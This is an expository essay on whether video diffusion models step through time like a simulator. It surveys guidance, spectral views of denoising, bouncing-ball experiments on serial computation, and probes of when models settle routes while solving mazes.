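Most of the learning happens in the third part. With Gaussian noise, comparing the steps reduces to computing squared errors, so the likelihood bound becomes a denoising loss. *An optimal control perspective on diffusion-based generative modeling* (2022) shows that in continuous time, the average negative ELBO equals the score-matching loss, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the network.

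The losses in actual use differ from this one in how much they count each noise level. Kingma and Gao write the common ones in a single form:

$$\mathcal{L}_w=\tfrac12\int w(\lambda)\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\rVert^2\,d\lambda$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise in the mixture, $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of it, and $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which is high for nearly clean clips. If the weight $w$ is 1 everywhere, the loss is the negative ELBO, apart from a constant. Kingma and Gao prove that if $w$ never increases as the clip gets cleaner, training is equivalent to maximising the ELBO on data with varying amounts of noise added. Flow matching along straight paths, as in Wan2.1's formula, meets this condition if the program picks $t$ uniformly. Picking $t$ non-uniformly changes the weight and can break the condition.

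Any positive weighting of the noise levels leaves the best answer at each level unchanged, so a network with unlimited capacity would learn the same distribution. The weighting does affect where a limited network makes its mistakes. In his blog post *Diffusion language models* (2023), the generative-model researcher Sander Dieleman argues that models trained for likelihood on pixels use too much of their capacity on detail that people can't see. Counting noise levels equally fits human vision much better, and he considers this one of the two main reasons for diffusion's success with images, along with guidance.

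This partly answers janus's question mark for diffusion on the objective test. Basic training pushes the model towards the probabilities of its data, and some versions do this by minimising a bound on the same kind of log penalty that GPT minimises. The match is loosest in fine detail. For Wan2.1, the theory also applies to the latent video, so the distribution fixes a rule that leads from one latent frame to the next.

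### How guidance changes the distribution

Most diffusion systems don't sample from the distribution they learned. They use classifier-free guidance, which makes the output follow the prompt more closely. During training, the program sometimes removes the caption, so the same network learns to denoise with and without one. During generation, the program gets both outputs at each pass and moves past the captioned one, away from the uncaptioned one:

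$$u_{\text{guided}}=u(x_t,\varnothing,t)+s\,\bigl[u(x_t,c,t)-u(x_t,\varnothing,t)\bigr]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for a missing caption. Setting $s=1$ gives ordinary generation from the caption, and larger values of $s$ exaggerate the difference the caption makes.

Guidance can improve quality substantially. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that an image model, DiT-XL/2, improved its FID from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at $s=1.5$. FID measures the statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Moderate guidance can bring images closer to real ones, even though it leaves the learned distribution, because it can compensate for some of that distribution's flaws.

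In the simple cases analysed in *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024), stronger guidance draws samples towards the edge of what the captioned distribution allows. If the score has any error, strong enough guidance pushes them past the edge, which fits the distorted pictures people get at high settings. The paper also proves that, contrary to a common assumption, guidance doesn't sample from a distribution proportional to $p^{s}q^{1-s}$, where $p$ is the captioned distribution and $q$ the uncaptioned one. Even that formula would depart a long way from the data. If a ball rolls left to right in 60% of clips that fit the caption and in 50% of clips overall, the formula with $s=5$ would make it roll left to right in 88% of samples.

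In *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, Jiang and Ma (2026) derived the distribution that guidance produces when the only randomness is in the starting noise. It is the product formula multiplied by a correction that builds up over the whole denoising path. The correction has no effect at $s=1$, but for $s$ above 1 it penalises paths through regions where the captioned and uncaptioned scores disagree strongly. With constant guidance and the standard noise schedule they studied, the correction gives much more weight to the noisiest passes than to the nearly clean ones.

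In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculated how far guidance moves the peaks of a distribution in one example. The captioned distribution has two humps, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The uncaptioned distribution has a single hump at 0. With a guidance strength of 3, their formula puts the peaks a little beyond −8 and 8, where the captioned distribution has almost no probability. Samples also crowd towards the one that the model would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero, although this crowding has a limit. They found both effects in large image models. These image tests don't show how much guidance distorts motion in video.

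A guided model still defines a distribution over clips, so the chain rule still gives it a next-frame rule. But this next-frame rule no longer matches the training footage, even if the network learned the footage perfectly. A video model can therefore pass the objective test in training and depart from it in use. Users can similarly change a base language model's distribution by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes probable tokens even more probable. Lowering the temperature is optional, but guidance is a standard part of how people use diffusion models.

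### Denoising as a law for whole clips

Perhaps the time-evolution test should apply to the denoising steps after all. The state would be the whole noisy clip together with its noise level, and the network would be the law by which that state evolves. This fits the mathematics of diffusion. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents three standard ways to derive diffusion models, based on likelihood bounds, scores and flows, and shows that all three describe the same evolution of probability distributions from noise to data. That evolution is governed by the Fokker–Planck equation, which physicists also use to describe particles that drift and spread.

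Dieleman develops the proposal in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024). Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies carrying the broad shapes and high frequencies carrying edges and texture. In natural images, power falls steeply as frequency rises, roughly in proportion to $1/f^2$, while random noise has equal power at every frequency. Added noise therefore hides the fine detail first. As a diffusion model removes the noise, progressively finer waves emerge, and the model has to generate each frequency band given the coarser ones. If power falls as $1/f^2$, halving the noise relative to the image doubles the highest frequency that stands out. Dieleman concludes that diffusion on images is approximately autoregression, with frequencies in place of tokens.

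He notes that the pattern holds on average over many images, not for each one, and that signal and noise overlap across a wide band, so the ordering is much less strict than a language model's sequence of tokens. The pattern also fails for raw audio, because the power in his speech and music clips peaked at around 300 to 400 hertz and didn't fall steadily with frequency.

Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, credit Dieleman's post as a strong motivation and test whether the order in which a model generates frequencies matters. They agree that standard diffusion generates low frequencies first, and they find the same falling power spectrum in video. Their alternative, EqualSNR, adds noise to each frequency in proportion to its power, so all frequencies disappear at the same rate and the model has to restore them at the same time.

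Image quality was about the same overall, though it varied by dataset. With 1,000 steps, one matched pair of settings on 128-by-128 pictures of churches gave an FID (lower is better) of 19.80 for EqualSNR and 23.22 for the standard process. Another matched pair, on small pictures of faces, gave 10.37 for EqualSNR and 6.59 for the standard process. EqualSNR did clearly better on fine detail. A simple classifier given only the highest frequencies could distinguish standard outputs from real images about 62% to 65% of the time, but its accuracy was close to chance with EqualSNR. These experiments, all on still images, suggest that diffusion can work well without going from coarse to fine, and that the order comes from the designer's choice of noise as much as from the pictures.

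This is a problem for treating denoising as a law in janus's sense. Changing the rules of the Game of Life makes the gliders change or vanish, but changing the noising process and training an ideal network on it leaves the probabilities of the final clips the same, even though every intermediate state changes. A user can also choose the number of denoising steps when generating a clip, and Lai and colleagues describe models that learn to jump from noise to data directly. Skipping steps isn't decisive by itself, since a physicist can also calculate where a ball will be in two seconds without tracing its path. But the ball does pass through the points in between, whereas nothing in the finished clip passes through the half-denoised states.

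Applied to video, Dieleman's argument suggests that a clip is generated in a different order from the one viewers see. A clip has frequencies along its time axis as well as across each frame. If power falls with frequency along the time axis too, slow changes that span the whole clip should emerge before quick ones. The ball's general drift across the table would settle before its wobble over a crumb, even if it hits the crumb in frame 2. Each frequency component extends over all the frames, so the first and last frames take shape together. The chain rule allows this order as well as the forward and backward ones, because any way of dividing a clip into parts gives a valid sequence of conditional probabilities. Denoising can therefore be a kind of autoregression without any step from one moment in the clip to the next.

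## Experiments on whether denoising can replace stepping through time

Denoising and stepping through a clip frame by frame both apply a fixed rule many times. Whether denoising can replace stepping through time matters most when later events depend on the outcomes of earlier ones. For example, if a white billiard ball hits a red one, which then hits a black one, nobody can predict where the black ball will go without first working out where the red one went.

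*The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether denoising can replace stepping through time, using clips of bouncing balls. Models that denoised a whole clip at once became less accurate as the chains of collisions grew longer, and extra denoising steps helped little. Models that generated the same clips a few frames at a time lost much less accuracy.

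### Five balls and one ball

The balls move without friction in a square box with sides of 10 units and lose no energy when they bounce. Each has a radius of 0.7 and its own colour. The model receives the first five frames of a clip of 25, 33, 41 or 49 frames and has to generate the rest. Two frames are enough to determine every ball's position and velocity, so there is only one correct continuation.

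The main setting has five balls, and the researchers kept only clips in which the balls collided with each other at least five times in 33 frames or at least eight times in 49. The control has a single ball, which hits only the walls, so a program can calculate its future position directly. The ball's centre can move between 0.7 and 9.3. If it starts at 5 and travels 6 units to the right, it would reach 11 without a wall. This is 1.7 past the limit, so the ball bounces back that far, to 7.6. For longer journeys, the program can first subtract all complete round trips of 17.2 units. With five balls there is no obvious shortcut, because each collision changes the velocities that determine the next one.

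The models are versions of Wan2.1, which the researchers trained from scratch on 20,000 clips for each setting. A 49-frame clip has 13 latent frames. Two hold the conditioning frames, and the model generates the other 11. The whole-clip version denoises all 11 together. The blockwise versions have the same architecture, but a mask hides later blocks from earlier ones, and the model finishes each block before it starts the next. Each version uses blocks of three, two or one latent frames. The paper calls the one-frame version autoregressive, although it still makes each latent frame by denoising.

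The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. The global error is the average distance between the generated balls and the true ones. This measure is harsh, because a slightly wrong angle at the first collision can send every ball to the wrong place, even if all the later bounces are lawful. The local error measures whether each frame follows from the ones shortly before it. To score frame 30, a program reads the balls' positions and velocities from the pixels at frame 25 of the generated clip, runs the true simulator forward five frames, and measures how far the balls in the generated frame 30 are from where the simulator puts them. A clip can therefore drift a long way from the true future and still score well. This makes the local error quite close to a test of janus's idea of a law that leads from one state to the next, although it tests the finished clip and not how the model made it.

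### Longer chains of collisions

For the larger models, with 867 million parameters, the local errors with five balls were:

| Frames in the clip | Whole-clip | One latent frame at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.670 | 0.613 |
| 33 | 0.718 | 0.604 |
| 41 | 0.856 | 0.606 |
| 49 | 0.883 | 0.607 |

The whole-clip model's error rises by about a third, while the stepwise model's stays flat. Neither error is small, though. If they are in the same units as the box, even 0.6 is most of a ball's radius. The global errors at 49 frames were 2.868 for the whole-clip model and 2.548 for the stepwise one, so both put the average ball far from its true position. Stepping made the events in a clip more consistent with each other, but the clip still didn't match the true future.

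The control used smaller models, with 217 million parameters. With one ball, going from 25 to 49 frames raised the whole-clip model's local error only from 0.220 to 0.246, and the stepwise model's from 0.201 to 0.220. With five balls and models of the same size, the whole-clip model's error rose from 0.799 to 1.055, and the stepwise model's from 0.664 to 0.739. Clip length therefore can't explain most of the whole-clip model's decline in local accuracy.

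The control's global errors complicate this. The whole-clip model's error rose from 0.310 to 1.417 and the stepwise model's from 0.162 to 0.471, so at 49 frames the whole-clip model's error was three times as large, even though a single ball can collide only with walls. A small error in the ball's speed could cause this, since it would hardly show over five frames but would add up over 44. Whole-clip generation thus seems to have some weakness on long clips that doesn't come from chains of collisions. The control is also easier because a model can't confuse its single ball with another. Five balls that passed through each other would be a closer comparison.

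On 49-frame clips, the large whole-clip model's local error fell from 0.991 with 10 denoising steps to 0.931 with 20 and 0.883 with 50, then rose to 0.889 with 100 and 0.916 with 200. If the model had been using the denoising steps to follow the collisions, its error on the longest clips should have kept falling as steps were added.

Reducing the block size helped much more. For the large model on 49-frame clips, the local error fell from 0.883 for the whole clip to 0.716 with blocks of three latent frames, 0.620 with blocks of two and 0.607 with single frames. The small model did slightly better with blocks of two (0.708) than with single frames (0.739). In both cases most of the improvement came with blocks of three, which cover about twelve ordinary frames, so a model can get much of the benefit of stepping from fairly large steps. By the paper's count, the large stepwise model needs 63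 trillion operations and the whole-clip model needs 77 trillion, so extra computation doesn't explain the benefit.

Among whole-clip models of similar size and compute, deeper and narrower networks had lower local error. The error was 1.466 with 10 layers, 1.420 with 20 and 1.172 with 30. Each additional layer lets a single pass do one more operation in sequence, whereas extra width only lets it do more at the same time. Depth didn't close the gap with stepwise models, though, as a whole-clip model with 90 layers reached 0.881, while a stepwise model of the same width reached 0.739 with 30 layers.

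The bad clips went wrong in a few recurring ways:

- **Tunnelling:** a ball passes through another one, or disappears and reappears somewhere else.
- **Splitting and merging:** one ball becomes two, or two balls become one.
- **Colour changes:** two balls swap colours, or one takes on another's colour.

Stepwise models made these mistakes too, but much less often. The local error mixes these lost identities with faulty mechanics, because the tracking program finds each ball by its colour. If two balls swap colours, the program records both as having jumped across the box, and if a ball splits, it records a centre somewhere between the halves.

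Stepping kept its advantage across three training runs, with a larger batch size, and when training started from Wan2.1's released weights instead of from scratch. In a blind comparison, 21 volunteers strongly preferred the stepwise clips to the whole-clip ones. The researchers had picked pairs with a large difference in local error, so the result supports local error as a measure but doesn't show how often a viewer would notice a difference.

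The experiments all used 20,000 training clips, so part of the gap could reflect how much each model can learn from that many clips rather than how much it can compute. A 49-frame clip gives a stepwise model eleven examples of how a short stretch continues, but it contains only one example of how a whole future follows from its opening.

### Why a perfect denoiser needs only one pass

Diaz Chao and colleagues also give a proof (Proposition 4.1) that, in an idealised case, extra denoising steps can't supply the missing computation. The proof starts from the fact that the balls have only one possible future. A denoising network normally has to average over all the clips that could be under the noise. If only one clip is possible, the average is that clip, and an ideal network can output it at once.

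Take a single pixel whose true value in the future clip is $w_0$. The paper mixes it with noise in slightly different proportions from Wan2.1:

$$w_t=\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\;w_0+\sigma z$$

Here $z$ is a random draw from a normal distribution and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. When only one value of $w_0$ is possible, the score $s$ points straight back towards it, and rearranging the formula for the score gives

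$$w_0=\frac{\sigma^2 s+w_t}{\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}}$$

Suppose the true value is 2, the noise variance is 0.36 and the noise draw is 1. Then $\sigma$ is 0.6 and $\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}$ is 0.8, so the noisy value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The score is (1.6 − 2.2)/0.36, or about −1.67. The second formula then gives (−0.6 + 2.2)/0.8 = 2. A noise draw of −1 gives a noisy value of 1.0 and a score of about 1.67, and the formula again returns 2.

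The proof feeds the network a blank clip, with every value at zero, so the noise isn't necessary. For this pixel the score is then 1.6/0.36, or about 4.44, and the formula returns 1.6/0.8 = 2. All the information about the future comes from the conditioning frames, and the network has to extract it in that one pass. If the pixel could be either 2 or −2 with equal probability, the blank input would produce a score of 0 and an answer of 0, which is neither value. More passes would then be useful for settling on one of the two, but they aren't needed when only one future is possible.

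If a network gives exact scores for clips of bouncing balls, a single pass must compute the result of every collision. A pass has a fixed number of layers, but longer clips contain longer chains of collisions. To be exact for clips of every length, the network would have to handle any number of collisions with the same number of layers.

### Problems that have to be solved in order

Most complexity theorists think that this is impossible for some problems. The Seriality Gap paper takes this point from *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025), which argues that for many tasks a model needs more steps in sequence, not just more computation, and compares this to sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different blanks at the same time, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, so extra people would have to wait.

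One of their examples is Rule 110, a relative of the Game of Life that runs on a single row of cells. Predicting a given cell many ticks later seems, in general, to require working through the ticks in between. Some patterns are easier to predict. A lone glider in the Game of Life moves 100 cells along its diagonal in 400 ticks, so its position can be calculated without running the rule. This shortcut stops working when several gliders collide. The single ball in the control is like the lone glider.

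Idealised billiard balls can carry out any computation if they start in the right arrangement. A general shortcut for predicting them would therefore be a shortcut for every computation of reasonable length. A large enough table could list the outcome of every starting arrangement, but its size would grow exponentially. Both papers depend on the widespread but unproved belief that no practical shortcut exists. The five-ball box has only its kind of collisions in common with the billiard computer, which makes it plausible that predicting five balls is hard in the same way but doesn't prove it.

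Proposition 4.1 assumes exact scores, which no real network has. Liu and colleagues prove a related theorem for scores that are only approximately right. The error from using finitely many denoising steps shrinks quickly as steps are added, so some fixed number is enough to make the correct answer more likely than not. Since each step passes through a fixed number of layers, the whole computation still has a fixed depth. The theorem requires that the score error be small enough and that the set of acceptable answers not become more complex as the problem grows. For the bouncing balls, that set always contains a single clip, but ordinary footage allows many futures, so the second condition may fail.

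A language model also has a fixed number of layers, so one pass has the same limitation. But GPT makes another pass for every token, and each pass can use the tokens from earlier ones. Liu and colleagues point out that transformers can solve harder problems if they write out intermediate steps before answering. In janus's terms, the rollout then helps compute the result as well as produce the text. For deterministic clips, the theorem implies that an accurate diffusion model's denoising steps can't play the same role.

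Liu and colleagues say that a problem can be hard in general even if most cases in practice are easy or an approximate answer is good enough. Their argument also doesn't favour stepping in every situation. A model that has the positions and velocities of all the objects can advance the scene with little computation. But if a ball rolls behind a wall and the model stops tracking it, the model has to reconstruct everything that has happened since, even if it generates frames in order.

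### How far the proof explains the experiments

The models in the experiments made large errors, so they were far from the exact scores that the proof assumes. The gains between 10 and 50 denoising steps also show this, because an exact network would have produced the answer after the first step. Liu and colleagues note that a network that doesn't match the score could, in principle, carry out any computation over its denoising steps, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful computation there. The evidence that this didn't happen with the bouncing balls is experimental: performance stopped improving with more steps.

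The theory is also about chains that grow without limit, so it can't predict where a particular model will start to fail. It doesn't imply, for example, that 30 layers are too few for eight collisions. Diaz Chao and colleagues answer the first difficulty by noting that training pushes a network towards the true score. They argue that the proof should therefore describe models better as they improve.

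In another experiment, the researchers allowed more than one possible future. Whenever a ball hit a wall, the simulator changed its speed by a random amount of up to 6 units in either direction, a large change for balls that start at speeds between 8 and 10. The researchers then measured the local error only between wall bounces, where the motion was still predictable. With the small models, the whole-clip error rose from 1.135 at 25 frames to 1.447 at 49, while the stepwise error fell from 0.826 to 0.727. At 49 frames, the gap between them was more than twice as large as in the version without randomness.

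They describe this result as preliminary. It suggests that whole-clip generation is also weak in nondeterministic worlds, but that the proof may not fully explain why. A stepwise model can determine how a ball comes off the wall before generating what follows, whereas a whole-clip model has to determine the bounce and its consequences together, which might be difficult for reasons unrelated to depth.

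Preechakul, Liu and Yutong Bai worked on both papers, so the experiments aren't independent support for the theory. The team has released its code and trained models, so others should be able to test the result fairly easily with more data or a better control.

### Learning a law or matching cases

A model could step through time perfectly and still apply the wrong law. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) asked whether diffusion models learn general laws of motion from video. Their models denoise whole 32-frame clips, and the study had no stepwise models for comparison.

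The researchers started with three simple situations: a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding head-on and a ball falling in an arc. They trained models of different sizes on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million simulated clips of each. Speeds in the training clips ranged from 1 to 4. The models received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest.

On new clips within the training range, the results were nearly perfect. For the rolling ball, a model with 310 million parameters and 3 million training clips had an average speed error of 0.012, while the measuring program has an error of about 0.010 even on true clips. For balls whose speed or size was outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce this kind of error. A model with 89.5 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the training set grew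 from 30,000 to 3 million clips.

When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on very slow and very fast balls and then gave it a ball of medium speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards a speed from the training clips. When they narrowed the gap between the slow and fast training speeds, the model generated the speeds in between correctly. In another experiment, the training clips contained only fast balls, some moving left and some moving right. Given a slow ball moving right, the model occasionally made it reverse direction, presumably because it treated a slow ball moving right as more similar to a fast ball moving left than the law of inertia would suggest.

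Kang and colleagues also tested models on unfamiliar combinations of properties. They trained one model on clips of red balls and blue squares. When they gave it three frames of a blue ball, it immediately turned the ball into a blue square, and it turned red squares into red balls. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. They compared other pairs of properties the same way and found that the models preserved colour most strongly, followed by size, speed and shape. They conclude that the models imitate the most similar training clips and don't extract a general rule.

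The order of preference may depend more on how many pixels a change alters than on physics. Changing a ball's colour alters nearly every pixel in it, while making it square alters only the edges. When the researchers used a ring instead of a square, so that a change of shape would alter many pixels, the preference for colour was no longer consistent.

"Imitating cases" also shouldn't suggest that the models can only replay clips. Kang and colleagues built more complicated scenes from eight types of object, such as balls, bars and jars, four at a time, in addition to a red ball. This gives 70 combinations, and they reserved ten for testing. Ten people judged whether the generated clips obeyed the laws of physics:

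| Combinations in training | Abnormal clips, familiar combinations | Abnormal clips, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

With enough variety, the models handled most of the new combinations. In simpler tests, a model trained on some clips of a ball bouncing off a wall and others of two balls colliding could generate a clip containing both events. Kang and colleagues recommend increasing the variety of combinations over adding more data. However, each combination came with 100,000 clips, so variety and the amount of data increased together in this comparison.

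### What this means for the time-evolution test

The failures outside the training range don't count against a model on janus's objective test, because the joint distribution of the training clips doesn't determine what follows an opening that never occurs in them. A model could match that distribution exactly and still turn a blue ball into a square, because the clips never included a blue ball. To keep it a ball, the model needs a bias toward simple laws that hold everywhere, and training on those clips doesn't guarantee one. Kang and colleagues cite similar evidence of case matching in language models that do arithmetic, so this weakness doesn't distinguish diffusion models from GPT.

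The bouncing-ball experiments are different because the test clips came from the same simulator as the training clips, with the same settings, so there was a correct next-frame rule to learn. By the chain rule, an ideal whole-clip model and an ideal stepwise model would assign the same probability to any given clip. In practice, similar whole-clip and stepwise networks trained on the same clips generated noticeably different clips. Generating in clip time is therefore more than an implementation detail, at least when events depend on each other in a long chain. This gives the time-evolution test some practical meaning, but the results with larger blocks suggest that a model can pass it to varying degrees.

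Other tasks may call for a different order. Diaz Chao and colleagues give maze solving as an example, since a model doesn't have to work out the route in the order the video shows it. They don't claim that stepwise generation is always better, and other studies find useful planning during denoising.

### From small worlds to commercial models

Small synthetic worlds let researchers identify exactly what a model got wrong and what its training data contained. They can't show how often commercial models make the same mistakes. Those models train on far more varied footage, and people usually judge a clip by whether it looks right, not by whether each collision follows from the one before. Diaz Chao and colleagues add that a model of natural video must also use capacity for appearance and uncertainty. It might therefore favour a plausible picture over a faithful chain of events, even if it generates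 in order.

Both teams tried to fix these problems by starting with models pretrained on real video. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, an open model, on the rolling ball. Its speed error was 0.0505 within the training range and 0.9081 outside it, compared with 0.0138 and 0.3583 for one of their own models trained from scratch. The Wan2.1 models that started from released weights also did worse than those trained from scratch. Pretraining didn't remove either problem, but the test videos were very different from the footage used in pretraining, so the results may underestimate how well the models handle ordinary scenes.

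Later papers on larger models don't settle the matter. *World Models* (2026), a survey, broadly agrees with Kang and colleagues and concludes that current video models capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but don't enforce physical laws. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) is more optimistic and reports that Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way that respects gravity and conserves momentum, but this is an observation about one kind of scene, not a measurement. A bouncing basketball is also a familiar sight, so a model could produce a good clip of one either by applying a general law or by closely matching its training footage.

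Prompts also make it harder to tell how a model arrived at an outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model that shows an apple falling may have worked out the motion from the scene, or it may have followed a prompt that included the fall. In the main experiments with simulated balls, the models received only frames, so they had to infer the outcome from the motion. A comparable test of a commercial model would need conditioning frames that determine what happens next, a prompt that doesn't reveal it, and an outcome that is unlikely to appear in the training footage.

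## What is decided at each denoising step, and what the network represents

In the bouncing-ball experiments, researchers judged finished clips. Other researchers have examined partly denoised clips, or the numbers inside the network, to learn how and when the events in a clip take shape.

### The proposal that models reason through frames

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) prompted much of this work. It tested Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 on mazes and other visual puzzles without task-specific training, and proposed that such models reason in a "chain of frames". In a clip of a maze, the marker moves a little further in each frame, so the frames might serve the same purpose as the intermediate steps a language model writes.

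If models worked this way, they would come close to passing janus's time-evolution test, since each frame would build on the one before. But the evidence consists of finished eight-second clips, and the paper treats Veo and the component that rewrites the user's prompt as a single black box. A clip of a marker moving from the entrance of a maze to the exit looks the same whichever part of the route the model settled first, and the rewriter could have supplied some of the solution. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3 and found it promising over short stretches but weak at long chains of cause and effect. That study also relied on outputs, so it assesses how well the model reasons without showing the order in which it works out a solution.

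### Several answers at once

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Video Reasoning* that the reasoning happens over the denoising steps instead. They studied the open models Wan2.1, Wan2.2 and LTX2.3, focusing on a version of Wan2.2 with extra training on visual puzzles. A half-denoised clip is too noisy to interpret, so they decoded the model's current estimate of the clean clip, which is what it would produce if it removed all the remaining noise in one step.

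The early estimates often contained several answers at once. In one maze, a robot took both the upper and the lower route, and over later steps the lower route grew stronger while the upper one faded. A plant moved towards four different shelves before settling on one, and an L-shaped piece appeared as overlapping copies at many angles. The researchers inspected 200 examples by hand and found something like this in 72% of them. They call the process a "chain of steps" and compare it to a search that explores several branches and prunes the bad ones.

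The overlaid answers are weaker evidence for a search than they look. The network's output is an average of possible clips, so a network that couldn't tell which route was right would show both, whether or not it was searching. Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary blur has no clear structure, whereas these candidates make sense as answers, and that the puzzle-trained model shows more of them than general models do. But an average of two sensible clips would have the same structure, because it would show both clips faintly overlaid.

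If a maze has only one correct route, an ideal network would output it on the first pass, so a network that shows two routes hasn't solved the maze yet. Later passes then choose between them. They might check the routes against the walls, or the random starting noise might determine the choice. If they check the walls, the network should end on the correct route more often than that route's strength in the early estimates would predict. Pictures of individual examples can't establish whether it does.

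### Removing steps and removing frames

Wang and colleagues also replaced every frame with fresh noise at a single denoising step, which cut the model's score on a puzzle benchmark from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing a single frame with noise at every step did much less harm. They take this difference as support for the view that the model reasons over the denoising steps.

This comparison is biased against the frames. Besides the prompt and the conditioning image, each pass receives only the noisy clip from the pass before, so replacing the whole clip erases everything the earlier passes did. But the network can rebuild a single missing frame from its neighbours, as Wang and colleagues explain. If a ball is at 3 in one frame and at 5 two frames later, the network can place it at 4 in between without a chain of reasoning.

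Their appendices contain a better comparison, in which they reduced the number of frames or the number of steps:

| Version of the model | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Puzzle-trained Wan2.2, about 100 frames and 50 steps | 0.685 |
| 17 frames | 0.663 |
| 5 frames | 0.619 |
| First and last frames only, after a few steps with all frames | 0.581 |
| 4 steps | 0.605 |
| Wan2.2 without the puzzle training | 0.371 |

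Going from about 100 frames to 5 lowered the model's score by 0.066, and going from 50 denoising steps to 4 lowered it by 0.080. These drops are close enough that neither the sequence of frames nor the sequence of denoising steps looks much more important than the other. Getting the model down to 4 steps also required combining the weights from its puzzle training with a second set of added weights, each at half strength, which could account for part of the drop. Using fewer frames, meanwhile, leaves less room to show the solution. Still, the model keeps most of its score with 4 steps, so it can't depend much on a long chain of them, at least for these puzzles. This agrees with the bouncing-ball result that extra denoising steps barely helped with collisions.

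### Routes through a maze

*Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) used a task that is easier to measure. In Frozen Lake, an elf must cross a grid to reach a gift without stepping into a lake. The first frame fixes the layout, so the model has to decide little else besides the elf's route. The researchers tested Wan2.2, with 40 denoising steps, and a version of HunyuanVideo-1.5 that needs only 8. They used more than 480 layouts, including mazes from a second benchmark.

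They decoded the estimated clean clip after various steps, as Wang and colleagues did. They mapped the movement in each clip by counting the pixels in each grid cell that differed from the background, across all frames. They then compared this map with the one from the finished clip using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the movement is spread over the cells in the same proportions and 0 if no cell has movement in both. On 163 four-by-four mazes, the average similarity for Wan2.2 was already 0.93 after step 5 and almost 1 by step 10.

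A similarity of 0.93 leaves room for a visible alternative. Suppose an early estimate contains the final route at full strength and a rejected route of the same length, through different cells, at strength $r$. The similarity is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

This is 0.71 if both routes are equally strong, and 0.93 if the rejected route is still about 40% as strong as the chosen one. So one route is usually clearly stronger by step 5, but others may still be present.

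The map also ignores clip time, because it adds up all the frames. A clip in which the elf walked the same route in reverse would score a perfect 1. The result therefore shows that the model fixes the path early. It doesn't show when the model fixes the elf's position in each frame, which matters more to whether anything steps forward in clip time.

Newman and colleagues then tested how easily the route could still change. They took the estimate after a given step, added fresh noise and let the model finish the clip again. The new routes differed from the old ones by at most 25% on their measure, compared with 68% for clips that started from different noise. Even clips restarted after the first step resembled each other far more than clips from different starts did. They conclude that the starting noise largely determines the route. In the basic procedure the starting noise determines the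 whole clip anyway, but this result means the first pass already extracts most of what matters for the route.

They apply this by checking early estimates of many clips and finishing only the best. With 400 passes through the network, a program can finish 10 clips, or check 73 after five steps and finish one. Early checking raised the success rate from 86.8% to 98.7% on four-by-four mazes, and from 9.9% to 19.7% on ten-by-ten mazes. The checking program needs the locations of the lakes, so the choice between routes comes partly from outside the model.

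The length of the route limited success much more than the number of lakes. Wan2.2 reliably solved mazes that needed up to nine moves, even on large grids, but it succeeded less than 10% of the time at thirteen or more. Newman and colleagues suspect that the clip is too short for the elf to walk that far, so they let the program start a new clip from the last frame of a promising one. For routes of 10 to 13 moves, generating several full clips and keeping the best solved 7.3% of mazes, early checking alone solved 16.4%, and chaining clips solved 67.3%. Chaining also used up to three times as many passes as early checking, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. For longer routes it solved only 14.6%, because errors built up from clip to clip. Chaining is a rollout of whole clips in which an outside program decides where each one starts.

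When a maze was too long for one clip, Wan2.2 sometimes moved the gift next to the elf. In another clip, a second elf appeared beside the gift and picked it up, while the first stayed stranded. A simulator that only stepped forward would instead run out of frames with the elf halfway there. These clips look more as if the prompt fixed the ending, by making it very probable that the elf reaches the gift, and the model broke the continuity of the objects to fit it. But in 63.5% of Wan2.2's failures on four-by-four mazes, the elf followed a sensible route and didn't arrive in time.

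### Where the studies conflict

Newman and colleagues say that the model commits to a route within the first few steps and that later steps mostly sharpen the picture. Wang and colleagues found that adding fresh noise did the most damage around steps 20 to 30 out of 50. They also describe moments when the model seemed to correct itself. In one, a rotated group of cubes had the wrong number of cubes at first and the right number later.

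The noise result doesn't really contradict early commitment, because the step where noise does the most damage isn't necessarily the step where the route is decided. If the route was already set at step 5, noise at step 25 would still erase it and leave fewer steps to form a new one. The studies also had different tasks, and the model Wang and colleagues used had extra training that might make it represent more alternatives.

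They disagree more directly about self-correction. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined denoising as part of a benchmark of 27 tasks, such as sorting objects and untying knots, and concluded that later steps mainly refine early estimates and seldom repair a mistake. Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5 made many mistakes, scoring 21.6 and 19.1 out of 100. The examples from Wang and colleagues show that a wrong early estimate can turn into a right answer, but not that this happens often. An early estimate with the wrong number of cubes may also be only a blur that the model hadn't resolved yet.

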